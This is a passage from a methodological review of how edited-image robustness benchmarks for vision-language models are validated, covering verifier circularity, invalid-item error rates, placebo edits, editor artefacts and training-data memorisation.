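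A simpler automatic check is to examine the distractor alone. Each item in *Back to the Question* has one relevant picture and up to five irrelevant ones. The paper uses the dataset's annotations, or a VLM where there are none, to find candidate distractors that could answer the question by themselves. For example, if the question is "Where is the wineglass?", any other picture containing a wineglass is unsuitable.

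For edited pictures, the equivalent would be to crop the picture to the added object and ask the question about the crop. This would catch many additions that give away the answer on their own, but it would miss those that change the answer only in combination with the original scene. For example, if the question is which tower is tallest, a crop showing only one tower isn't enough to answer it.

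Errors in such a check accumulate as the number of distractors grows. If 1% of the accepted pictures could answer the question, about 1% of the items with one distractor are compromised, compared with 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) of those with five. Average accuracy across three open models fell by 3.7 points with one distractor and by 13.3 with five, so compromised items could in principle have contributed to the larger fall.

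A test in the study suggests that uncertainty about which picture the question referred to was not the main cause of the drop. The researchers repeated the questions with a prompt that named the relevant picture, so that an answer based on any other picture was clearly wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL with five distractors, this recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost, so the other 10.8 must have a different cause. A builder of edited items could similarly make the question more specific, for example by asking about "the street lamp beside the bench".

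A model can also choose among several edits. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited pictures from a robot's cameras to predict which changes in its surroundings would make it fail. The editor Imagen 3 produced four versions of each picture. Gemini Pro 1.5 compared them with the original and the instruction, then picked the best or rejected all four.

Choosing from four attempted edits helps most when the editor usually succeeds. Suppose the checking model approves all good edits and 10% of bad ones, and selects a good edit whenever there is one. If half of all edits are good, bad edits make up 9% of the accepted pictures with one attempt and 2% with four. If one edit in ten is good, the figures are 47% and 40%.

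This check tests whether the edited image follows the instruction. There is no question, so it can't test whether the answer has stayed the same. It can still protect objects that the instruction mentions. When Majumdar and colleagues added a rubbish bin to a scene, they told the editor not to cover or change anything on the work surface, so the checking model could reject images that broke this rule.

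They also tested their predictions in more than 500 trials with physical robots under twelve changed conditions. Predicted and actual success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one control system and 0.19 for the other. The trials tested the whole pipeline without relying on the checking model, but they don't give an error rate for individual edits, because a prediction can be accurate on average even if some pictures are faulty. A comparable test for a VLM benchmark would be to photograph some scenes with real distractors and compare the results with those for edited pictures.

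### Using one model to certify a test for another

A VLM that verifies adversarial items may have the weaknesses that the items are meant to expose, and the effect on the test depends on how the verifier works. For example, if the verifier answers each question without seeing the reference answer, and the builder keeps only the items where the two answers match, the verifier would score 100% on the edited pictures when tested under the same conditions. Models with similar weaknesses would also look more robust than they are.

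For example, the verifier and the target model might each get 95 of 950 valid edited items wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. The check removes all 95 items that the verifier got wrong. The target model fails 35 of the remaining 855, so its error rate drops from 10% to 4%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would stay at about 10%. The check therefore favours models that resemble the verifier, which is the opposite of the bias from a filter that keeps only failures.

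Alternatively, the verifier can see the reference answer and judge whether it is right. This keeps more of the hard items, but the verifier may accept the answer too readily, as a human reviewer who has seen it may. The same model can also both write and check an edit. Bae and colleagues used a system prompt that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct answer to a mathematics problem and tells it to insert irrelevant sentences, solve the new problem, and start again if the answer has changed. They also had people verify the benchmark.

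A verifier that makes the same mistakes as a target model can also let invalid items through. If the verifier misses the second roll of tape, it accepts "no" as the correct answer to whether a roll is visible. A target model that also misses the roll is then marked correct, while a better model that detects it is marked wrong. The errors that remain after such a check therefore most hurt the scores of models that detect more than the verifier does.

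The circularity is weaker if the verifier has information that the target model lacks. If it is given the clean picture, the edited picture and an enlarged view of the changed area, it only has to find what changed, which can be much easier than answering the question. A stronger verifier helps for the same reason. Requiring the reference answer in every rotation of the answer options reduces lucky passes. A model that guesses independently among four options has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the reference answer once, but only a 1 in 256 chance of picking it in all four rotations. *Back to the Question* scores its target models this way, and the same rule could apply to a verifier.

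The studies discussed here contain little evidence on how well such verifiers match people. Ding and colleagues' automatic judge matched their annotators on 83 of 88 cases (94%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 98%). But that judge took only text as input, and the 88 cases exclude those on which the annotators disagreed, so the figure doesn't measure how well a VLM can recognise an invalid edit.

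Agreement between models cannot replace a human check that an edited item can still be answered. Bae and colleagues tested their method for extracting visual attributes from the models' reasoning by repeating it with another prompt and with another language model. The results correlated at 0.80 and 0.79, which shows that the method is fairly stable, but all versions could still share an error that a person would notice.

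### How low the error rate has to be

On Distract-Bench, Sun and colleagues measured a 3.6-point drop for GPT-5, a net loss of 18 of 506 items. If 3% of the items (about 15) were invalid, then in the worst case GPT-5 answered all of them correctly before the edit and was marked wrong on all of them afterwards. That would leave a net loss of only three items as evidence of distraction.

The expected drop in accuracy from invalid items is somewhat smaller, because GPT-5 also makes errors on clean pictures. The formula for blind participants, with b = 3%, c = 81.6% and w = 0, gives a drop of 2.4 points, or about 12 items. If GPT-5 still gives the reference answer on 40% of the invalid items (w = 40%), the drop is 1.2 points, or about six items.

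The formula can also give the share of invalid items that would explain a model's whole fall. If e is accuracy on the edited pictures and the scoring marks every reply to an invalid item wrong, then b · c = c − e, and so

b = 1 − e / c

The share of invalid items that could alone explain a model's relative robustness is 1 minus that robustness. For example, GPT-5's relative robustness is 95.6%, and a model that is never distracted would get the same score if 4.4% of the items were invalid.

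| Model | Net items lost | Invalid share that would explain the whole fall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 6 | 1.4% (7 items) |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 4.4% (22 items) |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 20 | 4.7% (24 items) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 | 7.9% (40 items) |
| OpenVLThinker | 65 | 15.6% (79 items) |

An error rate of 3% would hardly affect OpenVLThinker's result, but it could account for most of GPT-5's drop and more than all of Qwen3-VL-Instruct's. All the models answered the same items, so Qwen3-VL-Instruct's small drop is some evidence that few reference answers are plainly wrong. If 22 were wrong, Qwen3-VL-Instruct should have lost about 19 items because of them, and it would have needed to gain 13 elsewhere to end with a net loss of only six. That is possible because it had answered 77 clean items incorrectly, and an edited image can turn a wrong guess into a right one.

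Wrong reference answers distort the measured drop in one model's score more than they distort a comparison between models. Qwen3-VL-Thinking lost 2.8 points more than Qwen3-VL-Instruct. If 3% of the reference answers were plainly wrong, both models would lose about 2.5 points because of them, and the difference would hardly change. The effects of ambiguous items are less likely to cancel out, because one model may choose the reading that matches the reference while the other chooses the alternative.

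A small spot check can't establish an error rate this low. If 3% of a large set of items are invalid, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 22% of the time. If five of 506 items are invalid, an auditor would need to examine about 230 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five.

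## Separating the effect of added content from the effect of editing

A model may do worse on edited pictures than on clean ones even when reviewers have confirmed that every edited item can still be answered. The added object could cause the drop, but so could other changes made by the editor. An editor that regenerates a whole photograph to add one umbrella can also smooth the brickwork, sharpen a face, change the resolution and redraw small print, and any of these could lead the model to answer some items wrongly.

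### Placebo edits

A placebo edit passes the clean image through the same editor without changing its content, for instance with an instruction to reproduce the picture exactly. Suppose a model answers 82% of the questions correctly on clean images, 80% after a placebo edit and 74% with a distractor. Then

effect of editing = 82 − 80 = 2 points

effect of content = 80 − 74 = 6 points

Without the placebo, all 8 points would be attributed to the distractor. Using the placebo as the baseline also raises relative robustness from 74/82 (90.2%) to 74/80 (92.5%). The remaining 6 points still include any items whose correct answer the distractor edit changed, because a placebo can't reveal those.

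The subtraction assumes that the two edits disturb the rest of the picture equally, which may not be true. An editor that only has to copy a picture can stay close to the original, but adding a bicycle requires a shadow, perhaps a reflection, and some rearrangement of whatever was there before. A stricter control uses the same editor to add an object of similar size in the same place that doesn't suggest a wrong answer.

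| Picture | Traces of editing | New object | Suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no | no | no |
| Placebo | yes | no | no |
| Harmless object | yes | yes | no |
| Distractor | yes | yes | yes |

Each row adds one thing to the row above it, so the difference in accuracy between neighbouring rows is a rough estimate of how much that addition lowers accuracy.

A small net effect can hide many changed answers. Out of 1,000 items, the placebo might turn 50 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, a net loss of 20. A builder who collects every item that the model got right before an edit and wrong after it would collect all 50, even though the placebo added no content. Some of those 80 changes might also happen if the model answered the questions about the unedited images twice, so a second run on those images is an easy extra control.

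A placebo comparison also needs many items. With the same proportions of changed answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point loss runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points with 1,000 items. With 506 items, the number in Distract-Bench, it runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the loss could be zero.

Results from one editor and model can't be assumed to hold for others. The placebo in *ImageNet-E* lowered CLIP's accuracy by more than twice as many points as ResNet-50's, while regenerating photographs in *LANCE* barely changed accuracy. The noise, blur and fog tests in Distract-Bench can't replace a placebo made with GPT-Image2, because a blur filter and GPT-Image2 leave different artifacts.

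### A control for one of Google's editors

Kim, Lee and Park (2026) ran the most direct control on a VLM in *VLM-SubtleBench*, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot small differences between two similar images, such as which of two apples has been peeled further. For some pairs, they made the second image by having Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) recolour or remove an object. To test whether traces left by the editor affected the results, they had it rebuild one image in each of about 1,000 pairs that contained no edited image.

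| Measure | Original pairs | One image rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (%) | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Similarity of the model's captions to human ones | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Captions that a language model judged to match (%) | 26.3 | 27.3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the editor introduces no measurable bias. Their test was demanding in one respect, because rebuilding only one image of a pair creates small differences between the two images throughout. A model tasked with finding differences could easily have mistaken one of these for the answer.

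But they give no confidence interval and don't name the model. If the rebuilding changed 10% of the answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the confidence interval would extend about 2 points on either side of zero. They could therefore have missed an editing effect as large as the one in the example above.

The questions also limit how far accuracy can fall. Many have only two options, and random guessing scores 43.3% on the whole benchmark. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, an accuracy of 60.6% means that it knew only about 31% of the answers. If the editor spoiled the evidence for one in twenty of those, accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, because the model would still guess some of them correctly. On free-form questions that a model answers with 82% accuracy and can't guess, the same rate of damage would lower accuracy by 4.1 points.

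The result applies best to the photographs in Idis, because Bae and colleagues used the same editor and asked only for the broad class of a large object. It is weaker evidence about Distract-Bench, which was made with a different editor and contains many diagrams, where a single redrawn digit can change the answer.

### Real and generated source images

Lan and colleagues ran a control for image-generation artefacts, but it is not a placebo. Most of the pictures in SABRE start as generated images, and artefacts might make them hard to read. To check this, the researchers built 20 extra cases from real photographs for the Attribute part, in which the model counts an unusual number of parts. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 6 of these 20 cases (30%), compared with 26 of the 100 cases built from generated images (26%). The researchers take the similar scores as a sign that artefacts are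 not the main source of difficulty.

Twenty cases are too few to establish that. The 95% interval for 6 out of 20 runs from 15% to 52%, and for 26 out of 100 it runs from 18% to 35%. Accuracy on real photographs could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points lower to 27 points higher than on generated pictures.

More cases would narrow the interval but still wouldn't show whether editing itself affects the scores, because both sets were edited. If traces of editing made the parts harder to count, they would have lowered both scores. A control for editing would need unedited photographs of objects that really have an unusual number of parts, such as a chair built with five legs.

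The filter complicates the comparison further, because SABRE's items were selected from those that the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got wrong. If the 20 real-photograph cases went through the same filter, we would expect a low score wherever the pictures came from. If they didn't, the experiment compares unselected cases with selected ones.

The Texture part offers some further evidence on whether generated images are harder for models to read. Before editing, its generated pictures show familiar objects in their usual materials, and all six models answered at least 98% of the simple questions about them correctly. However, a model could have answered most of these questions without looking at the picture, since a mug, for example, is usually ceramic rather than furry. The high scores therefore don't rule out that generated images are harder to read when the answer is unexpected.

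### Seams, resolution and blank space

Some traces of editing are obvious. For example, a pasted object can lead a model to call a photograph a composite. Detecting the edit might distract the model from the question or make it give less weight to the pasted object, whose effect the experiment is meant to test.

Bae and colleagues pasted cut-outs at three sizes, but a larger cut-out also has a longer edge and looks more out of place. Pasting harmless objects at the same sizes would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the pasting.

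The main photographs in Idis include such a control. The same editor added the conflicting, aligned and irrelevant objects, but only the conflicting ones lowered accuracy much. Traces of editing can't easily explain the difference, because all three kinds of picture should contain them. Aligned objects could have helped the model and so hidden some of the damage from editing, but irrelevant objects give no such help, and they also lowered accuracy only a little.

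The comparison with the clean photographs is less reliable, because the edited ones have about 21 times as many pixels and the editor generated most of their fine detail. When the researchers resized pictures, accuracy peaked at about 512 to 1,024 pixels a side, so a gain from the higher resolution could have cancelled a loss from the editing. Running the clean photographs through the editor at 1,024 × 1,024 would remove this difference.

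The mathematics problems in Idis have a similar gap, although no generative editor altered them. The first distractor added both a new figure and the blank area that holds it, while the second, third and fourth each added only a figure. Accuracy fell mostly with the first distractor. The share of its attention that Qwen3-VL-Thinking gave to the picture while writing also changed mostly with the first, rising from 0.96% to 2.04% and then staying between 1.65% and 1.76%. The researchers attribute the rise largely to the picture's larger size.

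Part of the fall in accuracy may have the same cause. That cause can't explain all of it, because tables lowered accuracy more than geometric figures did in the same space. A diagram with an empty area beside it would be the right control, and it would be very easy to make.

### What repeated editing does to a picture

One placebo edit may leave traces too faint for a person to see. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) made them visible by repeating the edit. They gave Nano Banana Pro, a later Google editor, the instruction "Produce an exact replica of the provided image, with no alterations", fed the result back in and repeated this 100 times. They also tried other wordings, mirroring, rotation and adding fruit to a table. The full dataset has 28,000 images made from 13 starting pictures, and cost about $4,000 to produce.

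Damage such as static noise, a green tint and lost texture became obvious after 5 to 10 steps. Telling the editor to remove noise at each step didn't prevent it. Other editors damaged images in different ways. FLUX.2 scattered dots over objects, and Qwen-Image-Edit simplified textures and copied objects from the right side of a picture to the left. A copied object can change the answer to a counting question, so even after a placebo edit, someone needs to check that the original answer is still correct.

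Some changes appeared much sooner. Nano Banana Pro almost always cropped the picture in the first step. At its default setting, it also reduced a still life from 5,632 × 3,072 pixels to 2,816 × 1,504, halving the width and cropping about 2% of the scene's height. A route number of 20 × 30 pixels would shrink to 10 × 15, and an object at the edge could disappear. In a grid of cartoon faces with four eye colours, the editor began to lose some of the colours by the second step.

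The editor also made mistakes when asked to add a single object to the table. It sometimes replaced a fruit instead of adding one, and in one run it failed three times to add an eighth apple, then added a whole row. Newly added objects sometimes looked cleaner than the worn background around them. In a benchmark picture that has gone through several edits, that contrast could draw a model's attention to the distractor regardless of what it shows.

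Builders can't rely on standard quality scores to find such damage. Tang and colleagues tested 23 metrics that rate a picture without comparing it to a reference image, and 21 of them sometimes rated badly degraded copies above cleaner ones. One picture's BRISQUE score improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies (lower is better). Only two metrics, both built on large VLMs, consistently detected the decline.

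The study measured image quality, not VLM accuracy, and all its starting pictures were AI-generated. Most of the benchmarks discussed here edit each picture once, so the damage at step 20 does not indicate how much damage their edits cause. It is more relevant to pictures edited several times in sequence, as in the two-change runs of *EDCT-Bench*. A placebo for those pictures should pass through the editor the same number of times. When a first attempt fails, starting again from the original avoids accumulated damage.

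### Memorised images

A model may also answer a benchmark question correctly because the picture was in its training data. If an edit stops the model from recognising the picture, it has to work out the answer, and its accuracy can fall even if the new object doesn't distract it.

A model that has memorised 200 of 1,000 items might get all of those right and 75% of the other 800, for a score of 80%. If the edits stop it from recognising the memorised items, and it then gets only 75% of those right too, its score falls to 75%. The 5-point drop comes from the lost recognition, not from distraction or damage to the evidence.

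Overlap with training data is common enough to make this plausible. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three VLM benchmarks with three widely used collections of training images. It counted a benchmark image as contaminated if its CLIP similarity to a training image exceeded 0.9, and the highest contamination rate was 84.46%. GPT-4 then checked whether the caption of the matching training image gave away the answer to the benchmark question. The highest rate for this was 33.13%.

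These overlap rates don't show how many images a model has memorized, because two different photographs of the same landmark could exceed the threshold, and a model doesn't retain every image it trains on. But the true overlap may be higher, since the largest collection in the comparison had 100 million images, far fewer than many VLMs train on.

A model that has memorized a test question can look more robust than it is, because it can answer without the image and will keep answering correctly whatever an editor adds. Yang and colleagues cite Sphinx-X-MoE, a VLM that scored 43.6% on MMMU without the images, 17.9 points more than the language model it was built on. Running each question without its image would identify many of the questions a model can answer this way.

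A placebo edit only partly separates memory from distraction. If slight changes in texture are enough to break recognition, it fails after the placebo, and the loss counts as an effect of editing. If recognition still works after the placebo and fails only when a bicycle is added to the scene, the loss counts as an effect of content.

Yang and colleagues' edits suggest a further check. They alter existing benchmark items to reduce overlap with training data and vary the difficulty. An editing model called PowerPaint adds objects, removes objects that don't matter to the question or extends the scene beyond its borders, and a judge module checks that the answer still holds. Yang and colleagues expect additions and extensions to make an item harder and removals to make it easier. All the models they tested lost accuracy on the altered benchmarks, some of which also reword the question or add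 text to it. This overall loss could come from distraction, traces of editing or failure to recognize the image's content.

Comparing additions with removals is more informative. Both use the same editor and make the picture less familiar, so editing traces and the model's failure to recognize a memorized image should lower accuracy in either case. Distraction should lower it only when something has been added. However, removing content may simplify the scene and raise accuracy enough to hide the other losses. Dataset builders can avoid the memorization problem more directly by editing new photographs that no model has trained on and checking whether accuracy falls as much as it does on public benchmark images.
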